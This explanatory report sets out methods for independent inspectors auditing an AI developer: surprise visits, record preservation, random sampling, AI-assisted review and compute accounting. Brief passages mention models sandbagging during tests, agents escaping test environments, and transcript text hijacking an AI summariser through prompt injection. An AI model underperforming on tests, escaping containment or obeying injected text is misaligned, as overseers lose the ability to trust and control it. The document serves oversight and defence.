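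Under the same condition, some other obvious remedies can backfire, including publishing bad audit results and penalising attempts to deceive the auditor. Paying the factory less can make it take more care, because it has less to lose by failing the audit and therefore less reason to hide problems. By that logic, Tarnbrook's upcoming share listing makes extra auditing riskier, since the owners would lose a great deal from a bad report.

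This result is theoretical, and the paper acknowledges that the evidence that the condition is common in real supply chains is anecdotal. Nobody has measured how much money or effort an AI developer needs to hide problems. The model is still a good argument against just adding more visits of a kind staff already know how to pass. Inspectors would do better to look first for evidence that is hard to fake.

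### A trial in Danish hospitals

If notice mattered as much as in the worked example, surprise visits should find many more faults than announced ones. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) tested this in Denmark, where surveyors check hospitals against national quality standards. All 30 public hospitals were invited, and the researchers randomly assigned the 23 that took part, 12 to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones.

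To keep the assignment secret, the researchers gave every hospital a date for a meeting between its managers and the surveyors, and led all of them to expect a survey in the two days before it. Eleven hospitals had their survey on those days. At the other twelve, a doctor and a nurse arrived about three months early and spent two days checking the wards against 113 indicators.

The visits produced 16,202 usable measurements. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0% of checks on unannounced visits and 96.5% on announced ones. After adjustment, the rate was 0.6 percentage points lower on unannounced visits, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher (P = 0.54). The researchers had expected unannounced visits to find twice as many failures, 10% instead of 5%, and the interval rules out a gap that large. It doesn't rule out a smaller gap that would still matter.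 Announced visits found failures in 3.5% of checks, so an extra 2.5 points would mean about 70% more failures.

The trial is also a weak test of concealment, because the hospitals had little reason to conceal anything. The results were confidential and could not affect a hospital's accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers who expected a visit had no formal incentive to prepare, and that some may have chosen to do nothing, though there was no evidence of an agreement to do so. In the terms of the inspection game, P was close to zero. Removing notice makes no difference if people don't use it to prepare. An AI developer awaiting a verdict on its most valuable product would have much more reason to hide problems.

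Evidence from other health systems is thinner. An earlier Australian pilot suggested that more organisations would fail if surveyors came at short notice. After another trial in 2017, Australia made short-notice assessment mandatory for all its hospitals. The main American accreditation body moved to unannounced visits in 2006, but studies of hospital performance since then have left the effect unclear.

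### Surprise inspections of drug factories in India

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually inspects American drug factories without warning. Foreign factories making drugs for the American market may receive up to 12 weeks' notice, according to US Government Accountability Office (GAO) testimony reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. These factories have more to lose than the Danish hospitals did, since a bad inspection can end their access to the American market.

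In 2014 and 2015 the FDA tried short-notice and unannounced visits in India. In a letter quoted by Madhyamam, members of Congress later wrote that the programme appeared to have exposed widespread misconduct, including falsified quality records. But the FDA had picked factories where it already suspected serious problems, so announced visits might also have found a good deal, and the results can't show how much was due to surprise. The FDA then dropped the programme. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Send Follow Up Letter to FDA* claims that the agency saw it as an obstacle to closer collaboration with India, which would mean the programme ended for diplomatic reasons.

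The FDA started again in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024 it had done 114 inspections under the Indian pilot (94 unannounced) and 28 under the Chinese pilot (16 unannounced), according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). Pharma Manufacturing reported that the agency was still evaluating interim results in January 2025. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would make more unannounced visits abroad. That decision may well have been right, but the agency had not published a comparison that would show whether it was.

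The available figures don't show how much giving notice helps factories hide problems, because neither compares announced and unannounced visits to the same kind of factory. In its announcement, the FDA said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though it gave foreign factories notice. If so, weeks of preparation don't hide everything. But *FDA & Foreign Mfg Inspections*, from DCAT Value Chain Insights, reports that a GAO analysis had found similar levels of deficiencies in foreign and domestic factories.

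Differences between inspectors also make the comparison harder. According to New India Abroad, a congressional analysis found that two FDA inspectors reported no compliance problems in a combined 24 inspections in India. It also found that a third inspector reported none in 20 of 23 inspections in China but found problems in almost half of those he or she did in the United States. If these inspectors were lenient or hurried abroad, inspecting without notice would not have helped much, though some of the factories may have had no problems to find.

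Unannounced visits also create practical problems. According to FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022), the FDA had avoided them abroad partly because transport was unreliable in remote areas and inspectors needed escorts in restricted economic zones. The agency still gives notice of some domestic inspections so that the right records and people are available. It also plans to clarify that its staff should refuse hotels and transport arranged by the companies they inspect. AI evaluators could adopt this rule immediately, since a company that books an inspector's hotel knows when the inspector is coming.

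### More inspections in Gujarat

The researchers who tested new terms for pollution auditors in Gujarat also tested more frequent government inspections. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. They required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, too. The plants complied only slightly more.

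The extra visits probably went to the wrong plants. The regulator normally concentrated on plants it thought were dirty. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The extra visits were random, so they found fewer extreme violators. Since the regulator saved its harshest penalties for those plants, P was probably small for an average offender, and doubling v would then have little effect.

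Duflo and colleagues then used a model with key values taken from the experiment to estimate that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the weak effect of the extra visits comes directly from the experiment. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

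Inspectors who mix targeted and random checks at an AI developer should therefore make most of their visits targeted. But the random share matters more than it did in Gujarat, because a developer that knows which team the inspectors distrust can move a project to another team, while a plant can't easily move its chimney.

### Upper Big Branch and Theranos

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal law required inspectors to examine underground mines at least four times a year and made it a crime to give advance notice of an inspection. Federal investigators concluded that employees on the surface had nevertheless warned the crews below when inspectors reached the site. While the inspectors travelled underground, crews could correct ventilation or spread the crushed limestone that stops coal dust from exploding. The mine's former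 superintendent pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included the warnings, and a jury convicted its head of security of lying to investigators about them.

These visits were officially unannounced, but staff had enough notice to change the evidence before inspectors reached it. After the disaster, the mine regulator began surprise inspections in which inspectors sometimes took control of a mine's phones on arrival. Inspectors at an AI developer could hardly seize every laptop, and one message can reach 800 people in seconds. But they can split up on arrival and go first to the evidence that staff could change fastest. They can also ask to see the internal messages sent that morning, because a warning sent through the company's systems usually leaves a record.

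Theranos, a Californian company that claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood, defeated an inspection more simply. It had a laboratory upstairs with ordinary commercial machines and another downstairs with its own devices. According to John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018), which draws on interviews with former employees, managers told staff not to enter or leave the downstairs laboratory when an inspector came in late 2013, and the inspector saw only the one upstairs. In September 2015 a former laboratory worker, Erika Cheung, wrote to the federal regulator. The regulator inspected the company that autumn and reported in January 2016 that some of its practices put patients in immediate jeopardy.

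The inspector needed to know that the second laboratory existed. Surprise alone would not have been enough, since staff can close a door in a moment. Before a visit, inspectors can get floor plans from the landlord and ask for a list of doors with badge readers. During the visit, they can walk through every room that appears in either. An AI developer can also hide a system by setting the permissions on inspectors' accounts so that one project never appears in their searches. To check for this, inspectors can sit beside a randomly chosen employee, run the same search on both accounts, and ask about any difference.

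### What surprise protects at an AI developer

Brundage and colleagues propose keeping findings up to date through periodic deep assessments of governance and safety culture, reviews of major changes after a new release or serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of fast-changing systems. Inspectors also have to consider how quickly staff could deliberately change something to hide a problem.

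| Evidence | How quickly staff could change it | How much surprise helps |
|---|---|---|
| Informal practice, such as sharing passwords or ignoring an alarm | At once for a day; slowly for good | A lot |
| Installed hardware | Days or weeks for a large cluster | A lot, though short notice may do as well |
| Jobs running on the machines | Seconds to minutes | A little, if inspectors see them before anyone stops them |
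| Policies and decision records | Hours to alter one; much longer to make them all agree | A little |
| Model files | Minutes to delete or move a copy | Very little |
| Logs that staff can edit remotely | Minutes, from anywhere | Almost none |

The best reason for a surprise visit is to see informal practice, which may differ from written policy. A company's policy may say that two people must approve any change to a safety filter, but an inspector who sits with the team on an ordinary day may see one engineer approve his own change from a colleague's open laptop. With a week's notice, the team would follow the policy for as long as the inspector stayed. A brief visit can also make a team look worse than it is, since any team has bad days, so the inspector should ask how often engineers approve their own changes and look for the same pattern in older records.

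Hardware is hard to hide because thousands of AI chips sit in heavy racks with their own power and cooling, and moving them takes time, vehicles and people. An inspector who arrives unannounced can count the racks and see which are running. But the racks look much the same whatever they are computing, and an employee can stop a job remotely before the inspector gets through the gate. The inspector therefore needs other evidence to establish what the machines were doing before the visit.

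Surprise visits are least useful for protecting logs that staff can edit. An administrator can change the logs remotely before, during or after the visit. Advance notice gives the administrator more time to make the changes consistent, but simply deleting entries takes no preparation. Inspectors need a copy of the logs that staff can't alter, ideally one made before anyone had a reason to tamper with them.

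Published accounts of the 2026 agreements mention no right for visiting evaluators to arrive unannounced, but an evaluator with a desk and an employee's access, as METR is to have at Anthropic, can presumably visit a team on any day. Tarnbrook's inspectors, who have 16 weeks before the share listing, could combine the two arrangements, starting with a two-week scheduled visit to read documents and hold the interviews that need particular people. Meanwhile, Tarnbrook and its data-centre operator would complete security checks on every inspector so that later visits needed no new paperwork.

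The remaining 14 weeks contain 70 working days. The inspectors would pick two at random for unannounced visits, one to the offices and one to the data centre. They would also keep the right to a third visit, because staff who know that the last visit is over can relax. The chance of a planned visit on any day is only about 3%, so an employee might risk hiding something for an afternoon. But a team that wanted to be sure inspectors never saw a forbidden practice would have to stop it for all 14 weeks.

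## Securing records, and responding when they are withheld

An unannounced visit does little to protect records that staff can edit from anywhere. Tarnbrook's inspectors should therefore secure the records before they ask about the spring training run, because staff will learn from the first pointed question which files matter.

### The records worth having

| Record | What it can establish | Main weakness | Separate record to compare |
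|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Which models the company trained, when, and on what data | The training team often administers them | Invoices for data and computing power |
| Evaluation logs | Every run of a test, including runs the company never published | A tester can delete a bad run | Requests the test sent to the model |
| Release decisions | Who approved a model, on what evidence, and over whose objections | Someone can write or tidy them afterwards | The time the model actually reached users |
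| Incident reports | What went wrong and what the company knew at the time | Staff may never file one | Security alerts and customer complaints |
| Internal messages | Informal objections, instructions and workarounds | Automatic deletion; private phones | Copies held by other people in the conversation |
| AI agent transcripts | What the company's AI agents did, and on whose instructions | Enormous volume; some agents may run without saving one | Logs of the outside systems the agents contacted |

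Each agent transcript contains the instructions the agent received, the text it wrote as it worked, and the commands it ran. Nobody writes transcripts with an inspector in mind, so they can preserve details that a formal report leaves out. If an agent helped restart Tarnbrook's spring run after a crash, its transcript may include the model's working name.

A transcript may also be the only record of an incident. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said in November 2026 that AI companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A missing incident report may therefore mean nobody noticed the incident.

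### Preserving and copying

The inspectors begin with a preservation notice, a written instruction to keep records. Lawyers send similar notices when they expect a lawsuit. The notice to Tarnbrook should list the kinds of record and the period, name a person responsible for each system, and tell administrators to switch off automatic deletion. It should also cover work messages on private phones and the laptops of people who leave. It should apply to every model since January and not mention the spring run, so that it protects that run's files without revealing the inspectors' interest in them.

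Automatic deletion can destroy evidence even if nobody intends to conceal anything. When Epic Games sued Google over its app store, many of Google's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours unless employees chose to save them. The judge found that Google had failed to preserve evidence, and in 2023 he told the jury it could infer that the lost chats would have been unfavourable to the company.

The notice also warns anyone planning to delete a file. Including a duty to preserve records in the access agreement, months earlier and as a routine term, can reduce this risk. The inspectors can also take their copy on the morning the notice arrives, before the first interview. They should start with indexes, edit histories and logs, which are usually smaller than the files they describe and can reveal later changes to them. For each file they compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes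 if even one letter of the file is altered. Both sides keep the hashes, so neither can replace a file unnoticed.

Tarnbrook may reasonably object that a broad copy would contain customer data and trade secrets. An outside custodian could hold the copy in encrypted form and release only what the access agreement covers. In 2009, European competition officials copied data at the French offices of Nexans, a maker of power cables, and searched it later in Brussels with the company's lawyers present. The EU's highest court upheld the practice in 2020.

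Searching a copy also prevents the company from seeing what the inspectors are looking for. If they type the name of a project into Tarnbrook's own document system, an administrator may be able to read the search the same day. For official evaluations of AI models, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission require a developer to disable logging that could track its access. Disabling the logging makes it harder for the company to trace a leak. A custodian could instead keep the access log and open it only if someone suspects a theft.

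A copy won't include a conversation that nobody wrote down, and it may not include a file that staff deleted earlier. Backups sometimes still contain deleted files, so the notice should cover backups too.

### How large a sample to draw

The inspectors can't read everything, so they read a sample, which they should choose themselves. Tarnbrook hands over its full index of decisions before the inspectors draw the random numbers that select the sample. If staff knew the numbers first, they could alter just those records.

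Suppose Tarnbrook made 2,000 decisions to release or change a model in the past year, and 20 of them broke its own rules. In general, let N be the number of records, K the number of bad ones and n the number the inspectors draw. The chance of finding at least one bad record is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When bad records are rare, 1 − (1 − n/N)^K gives nearly the same answer and is easier to work out.

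| Bad records left in the files | Sample | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 100 | About 64% |
| All 20 | 278 | About 95% |
| 10, after staff removed the other 10 | 278 | About 78% |
| 10, after staff removed the other 10 | 515 | About 95% |
| None, after staff removed all 20 | Any size | 0% |

Removing ten files might take a few minutes, and the inspectors would have to read nearly twice as many records to make up for it. They would do better to draw the sample from a list that the decision-makers don't control. For example, the computers that run Tarnbrook's models may automatically record every change. If the inspectors pick 278 of the 2,000 changes on that list and ask for the record of the decision behind each one, removing files no longer hides the bad cases. All 20 are still on the list, and ten would show up as breaches and ten as changes with no decision on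 file, so the chance of finding at least one returns to 95%. Financial auditors use the same approach to test whether a set of records is complete.

These figures assume that the inspectors recognise a breach when they read about one. If they had only an even chance of recognising each breach, and all 20 were still in the files, they would find at least one in a sample of 278 about 76% of the time. A clean sample also doesn't rule out a single hidden decision, since one decision among 2,000 has an 86% chance of being left out of a sample of 278. Random sampling is therefore good at finding repeated breaches, but inspectors looking for a single large secret, such as the spring run, need to search for it directly.

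### Comparing records and repeating tests

One person can rarely alter the records of several teams. The training team could leave the spring model off its list, but the testing team may have a request to evaluate it, the finance department may have a record of paying for its data, and the computing cluster's logs may show that its machines were in use.

Dates are often the easiest details to compare. Suppose a release decision dated 12 May records that the safety tests were complete, but the evaluation log shows that the last test finished on 14 May. Somebody may have backdated the decision, or the tester may have repeated a job that crashed. The inspectors should look at the decision's edit history before asking its author about the mismatch, because the author might otherwise give whichever explanation the inspectors seem ready to accept.

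Inspectors should also repeat some of the company's own tests, as AAL-2 auditors would. The inspectors choose the tests, and they need the saved model, the exact instructions it received, its tools, the number of attempts allowed, and the scoring method.

Suppose Tarnbrook reported that its model complied with 12% of 1,000 harmful requests. Chance alone would rarely make a second run differ by more than about 3 percentage points, so a result of 18% would need explaining. A safety filter might have changed between the two runs, or Tarnbrook might have run the test many times under slightly different settings and published the lowest result. The second run can't show which happened, but a complete evaluation log can, because it lists every run.

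A matching result offers little assurance if the company supplied a different model from the one it uses. Brundage and colleagues suggest developing statistical signatures, patterns in a model's behaviour that would help auditors confirm that the audited and deployed models are the same. They also want auditors to look for sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. A model that sandbagged in the company's test might well do so again in the repeat, so matching scores could both be too low.

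### Reading records with AI

Even a good sample leaves more internal messages and agent transcripts than a small team could read. The researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack gave much of this work to AI agents, with disappointing results. But people reading quickly also miss things. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared software-assisted and manual review of Enron's emails in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (2011). On average, the software-assisted teams found about 77% of the relevant documents, against 59% for manual reviewers. Their software was much simpler than today's AI, but the lawyers had a defined topic for each search, whereas an inspector may not know what a concealed problem looks like.

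The inspectors also have to decide whose AI to use. Brundage and colleagues suggest AI-powered summaries for material too sensitive to share directly with auditors. This could let inspectors learn about records that a company would otherwise refuse to show anyone. But if the company supplies the tool, it controls what they learn. It could leave a folder out of the index, instruct the model to describe incidents mildly, or read the inspectors' questions.

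The tool could also mislead the inspectors without anyone intending it. Tarnbrook's internal assistant might have a standing instruction never to discuss unreleased models, a sensible precaution against leaks. An inspector who asked it to list every model trained in the spring would then get an incomplete answer.

The safest arrangement is for the inspectors to choose the tool and run it on the custodian's machine, with no connection to the company. If the material can't leave Tarnbrook, they can bring a model from another developer and install it on an isolated computer there. They should still test the tool, because even an independent one may analyze the material poorly.

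Inspectors can test the tool by planting documents with known contents in the copy. If it finds 34 of 40 planted reports of broken rules, its measured success rate is 85%, though with so few documents the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 93%. Planted documents may also be easier to find than real ones, since an employee hiding something would probably not describe it plainly.

The inspectors should also read a random sample of the messages the tool rejected. Suppose the tool marks 5,000 of 200,000 messages as relevant, and the inspectors read 300 of the other 195,000 and find none that are relevant. They can then be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the rejected messages are relevant. But 1% would be 1,950 messages, so they might still have missed a great deal.

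Agent transcripts can contain text that an AI summarizing them takes as an instruction. A sentence telling the reader to ignore a file may have been harmless in the original task but could alter the summary. For any important finding, a person should read the original passage and the text immediately before and after it.

### When companies obstruct investigators

All these methods assume that the company gives inspectors its records or at least leaves them intact. Three companies in other industries locked, delayed access to, or deleted evidence that official investigators had come to collect.

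In May 2015 tax investigators arrived at Uber's Montreal office with a warrant. Managers alerted headquarters in San Francisco, where staff remotely logged off every computer in the Montreal office, and the investigators left without the records they wanted. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Uber had used this remote system at least two dozen times in various countries. Uber said it had security procedures to protect its data and that its policy was to cooperate with valid searches.

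In March 2011, guards at Samsung's plant in Suwon held up officials from the Korea Fair Trade Commission, who were investigating mobile phone prices. The regulator said staff used the delay to destroy documents and replace computers. Samsung later handed over an entry log that omitted an employee involved in replacing the computers.

In March 2023, the European Commission inspected International Flavors & Fragrances, an American company. After learning of the inspection, a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The Commission's officials noticed, and the company then admitted the deletion and helped recover the data.

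| Company | Penalty for obstruction | Could it deter? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | No fine for the Montreal lockout appears in public accounts | Hardly, if companies expect the same treatment |
| Samsung | 400 million won (about $350,000), plus 2.38 billion won added to its fine in the pricing case | Unlikely; together, about nine minutes of its 2011 revenue |
| IFF | €15.9 million, or 0.15% of annual turnover | Perhaps for a careless company; weakly if the messages would prove a serious offence |

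The IFF fine is the largest of these, but a company could still gain by deleting messages and paying it. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for taking part in a cartel. If deleting messages reduced the chance of a fine that size by more than 1.5 percentage points, the company would on average save more than the 0.15% of turnover that IFF paid. The Commission had halved IFF's fine because it cooperated, which encourages companies to own up but also reduces the penalty for getting caught. The legal maximum for obstruction, 1% of turnover, would raise the break-even point to 10 percentage points.

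A fine on the company may do even less to deter an employee from deleting records. Penalties on individuals address this directly. In 2012, South Korea introduced prison terms of up to three years for deliberately blocking competition investigators. In the United States, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Neither law would normally cover obstruction of a voluntary AI evaluation.

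An early copy would have made Uber's lockout pointless for any records it included, and it would have preserved whatever Samsung's staff had stored on a central server. It would not have preserved messages on a private phone unless the investigators had secured the phone first. AI inspectors should also expect that the company can suspend their accounts in seconds, as Uber did with its own staff. The access agreement can treat any unexplained loss of access as a refusal from the moment it begins.

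### What regulators can compel

Official investigators can demand evidence that a voluntary evaluator can only request. In the EU, their powers over general-purpose AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, does most of the investigating.

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that the Act requires a model developer to write, and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The developer may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading.

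*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if this information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models. The July rules that let officials disable logging also let them request source code, model weights, the machines that host the model, and every level of access employees have. When the European Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months.

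The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum applies whether a developer breaks the Act's rules for models, refuses access or gives misleading information. In EU competition law, the maximum fine for obstruction is a tenth of the maximum for the main offence.

The power to enter a building, which none of these articles mentions, comes from the Digital Omnibus, a law published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 that amends the AI Act. It lets officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and record their answers, and seal rooms during the inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if appropriate. Officials may need permission from a national judge, who cannot review whether the inspection is necessary.

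Under the European Commission's text of *Article 75*, these extra powers apply only to AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, with exceptions for some uses such as law enforcement. A chatbot that runs on its maker's own model would probably qualify, but the right of entry does not appear to cover the maker's separate duties for the model itself.

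| Power | Over developers of general-purpose models | Over AI systems covered by Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain documents | Yes | Yes, by binding decision; a reply to a simple request is voluntary |
| Examine the technology | Yes, including code and weights | Yes |
| Order the company to preserve records | No express power in Articles 91 or 92 | Yes |
| Enter premises and question staff there | No express power in Articles 91 or 92 | Yes, but only at premises in the EU |
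| Penalise refusal | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Fines, and up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of refusal |

An American developer could therefore receive an EU demand for its model's weights without having to admit an EU inspector to its headquarters. The Omnibus also permits remote inspections, and officials at a European office might be able to read files stored elsewhere. It is less clear how much access they could have to files on an American server, and no court has had to decide this.

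It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model before its release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they do apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. On that view, Tarnbrook's spring model could stay outside the Act as long as it remained inside the company and did not affect the EU market. The inspectors would then depend on their contract for access to its records.

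The Commission has mostly used its power to ask for information. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, including questions about security and outside evaluation. In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their agents had escaped from test environments and which incidents had happened in Europe. ECO reports that Virkkunen told reporters both companies had been reporting incidents as required, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Officially, the Commission had only requested information, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not until January.

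Whether the fines could deter an AI developer depends on how much it would gain by hiding something. Suppose Tarnbrook has an annual turnover of €2 billion and expects a stock market value of €40 billion. The maximum fine under Article 101 is €60 million. If news of the undeclared model would reduce the company's value by 5%, its owners would lose €2 billion, more than 30 times the fine. A daily penalty of up to about €274,000 under the Omnibus would make little difference.

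The Commission's power to keep a model off the EU market while it investigates is a stronger threat. But it can use this power only in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. If a company has hidden the evidence, the Commission may never have enough to act.

### Drawing conclusions from a refusal

An inspector who can't obtain a record still has to decide what to report about it. If a party deliberately destroyed evidence, a court may presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party, which lawyers call an adverse inference. Financial auditors are more cautious. Under their standards, a refusal to provide records is a reason to withhold assurance, not proof that the accounts are false.

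The international standard ISA 705 distinguishes two situations in which an auditor can't get enough evidence. If the possible errors are material (large enough to matter to a reader) but confined to one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are sound except for what the auditor couldn't check. If the possible errors are material and pervasive (affecting the accounts as a whole), the auditor issues a disclaimer, which gives no opinion.

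Under ISA 705, when managers impose the restriction, the auditor asks them to remove it. If they refuse, the auditor tells the people who oversee management, usually the board, and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If this fails and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor resigns where that is practicable and lawful, or otherwise disclaims. The American standard, AS 3105 from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), says that an auditor should ordinarily disclaim when a client significantly restricts the audit.

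An adverse opinion is different, because the auditor is stating that the accounts are materially and pervasively wrong and needs evidence of this. By the same reasoning, if Tarnbrook withheld its training logs, the inspectors could report that they could not establish whether it had trained an undeclared model, but not that it had trained one.

American securities regulators generally won't accept a listed company's accounts if they carry a disclaimer, but an AI developer that receives one from a voluntary evaluator can usually keep selling its products. The evaluator would have more influence if customers, insurers or investors agreed beforehand to require a completed inspection.

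A voluntary evaluator can still write the consequences of refusal into the contract. The contract should set a deadline for each request, list the acceptable reasons for refusing, name the board member who hears disputes, and allow the evaluator to disclose publicly that a request was refused. Tarnbrook's inspectors might allow five working days for ordinary records and one day for records that staff could easily change. After that, they would take the request to the board and look for the same facts in other teams' files. If neither worked, they would withhold any favourable conclusion that depended on the missing evidence.

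Inspectors can test a company's reason for withholding records by proposing a fix for the problem it cites. Suppose Tarnbrook won't hand over its agents' transcripts from April because they contain customer data. The inspectors could propose that the custodian remove the customer data first. If Tarnbrook agrees, the inspectors get most of what they need. If it still refuses, customer data no longer explains the refusal, and the inspectors have a better reason to suspect concealment.

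Inspectors should treat deletion after a preservation notice as more serious than a refusal, because the company can't reverse it by changing its mind. But they need to find out who deleted the records and whether managers knew. One engineer might have erased a test to hide his own mistake. If Tarnbrook promptly reports this and restores the file from a backup, the inspectors have little reason to distrust the rest of the company. If several teams lost records from the same fortnight, the inspectors should recheck other findings that rely on those teams.

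As a last resort, the evaluator can leave and publicly explain why, if the contract allows it. This would embarrass a company that had advertised the inspection, particularly in the weeks before a share listing. But the evaluator would lose its access and perhaps its chance of working with other developers, so the company may doubt that the evaluator would do this.

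## Checking how computing power was used

If Tarnbrook withholds its training logs, the inspectors can still estimate how much computing its chips did in the spring and compare that with the work it declares. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of the computing, little is left for a large undeclared model.

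Outsiders can check an AI developer's use of computing power with less help from staff than any other part of its work. An employee can copy a model or a dataset onto a few drives, but training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks. Only a few companies make those chips, and running them takes a great deal of electricity and cooling. The manufacturer, shipper, data-centre operator and power company therefore all keep records that the developer's staff can't edit.

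Staff still control some of the evidence. They usually compile the list of chips the company owns, and they know whether it has rented more from another cloud provider. They also label each computing job and run the monitoring software. If the inspectors relied on Tarnbrook for all of this information, they would learn only whether its figures were consistent with each other.

### Building the account

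*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that a cloud provider could use to estimate each customer's computing:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Tarnbrook's data-centre operator reports that it supplied 100,000 chips for 90 days, but Tarnbrook might also have rented chips elsewhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that customers could divide their work among several providers, and suggests that providers share information to prevent this. Voluntary inspectors can't require providers to share information, but they can check the payment records of Tarnbrook and its subsidiaries for payments to other providers.

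Over 90 days, 100,000 chips can provide 216 million chip-hours, minus any time lost to repairs. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so the operator should have good records. For simplicity, this example assumes that no chips needed repairs.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical maximum speed that it achieves. Chips often wait for data from memory or from other chips, so even well-run training stays far below 100%. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and averaged 40% utilisation, the total is

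100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The inspectors then add up the declared jobs. Training a language model ordinarily takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for every token (a word or part of a word) the model reads. Tarnbrook's main model has a trillion parameters and read 20 trillion tokens, so its training needed about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

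| Tarnbrook's spring account | Operations (× 10²⁶) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total | 3.11 | 100% |
| Main training run | 1.20 | 39% |
| Experiments and smaller models | 0.95 | 31% |
| Answering customers | 0.66 | 21% |
| Testing and generating data | 0.20 | 6% |
| Unexplained remainder | 0.10 | 3% |

The remainder is 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a substantial model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than that. But the inspectors can't conclude that Tarnbrook hid a model, because the declared jobs would account for all the operations if average utilisation was really 38.7%.

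Whether they notice the run depends on how accurate the account is. Suppose they investigate any remainder larger than twice the account's typical error (its standard deviation), and errors follow a bell curve. Their chance of investigating would be about 9% if the typical error is 5%, and about 89% if it is 1%. Counting the chips more carefully wouldn't help much. If the typical error is 0.1% for the count, 0.5% for the hours and 5% for utilisation, the combined error is still about 5%.

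Dividing the account into shorter periods would help more. At 40% utilisation, the undeclared run would need about 6.9 million chip-hours. On 20,000 chips, it would last two weeks and take up a fifth of Tarnbrook's computing during that time. If Tarnbrook spread the run over the full 90 days, it would occupy about 3,200 chips throughout, with no declared work to explain their use. The inspectors should therefore draw up separate accounts for each week and each group of machines. They could use a tip from an employee to decide where to start.

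### Why utilisation is hard to measure

Baker and colleagues report that a chip's utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Companies may not know their own figures. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), engineers at NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, describe a review of large internal clusters. Training averaged about 20% utilisation over two weeks, below the 35–50% they considered healthy. A figure was reported for only about 20% of the workloads. For one job on 288 chips, the reported figure was 54%, but the chips' own counters measured 26%. The software's formula didn't suit the model's design, and this honest mistake caused a far larger error than the one that would hide Tarnbrook's run.

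Pedersen and colleagues propose estimating utilisation from the counters instead. They multiply the share of time a chip's main arithmetic units are busy by its clock speed as a fraction of the maximum. In controlled tests, after a correction, their estimate was within 2 percentage points of the utilisation they calculated from the work itself. But if utilisation is 40%, being off by 2 points in the same direction across the cluster makes the estimate of total computation wrong by 5%. The company also controls the machines that read the counters. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, note that using such readings against a dishonest operator would require tamper-resistant equipment and trusted monitoring software that don't yet exist.

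Inspectors could also count chip-hours and assume that the company worked efficiently. Tarnbrook's main training run took 83 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If the inspectors think a competent team could have reached 50%, they would accept 67 million and ask about the other 17 million, which is more than twice what the undeclared run needed. This stops a company from hiding work by exaggerating how slowly its declared jobs ran. But it also casts suspicion on honest companies that use their chips inefficiently, as NVIDIA's teams apparently did. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such companies become more efficient. That might work between governments, but it would give an independent inspector a conflict of interest.

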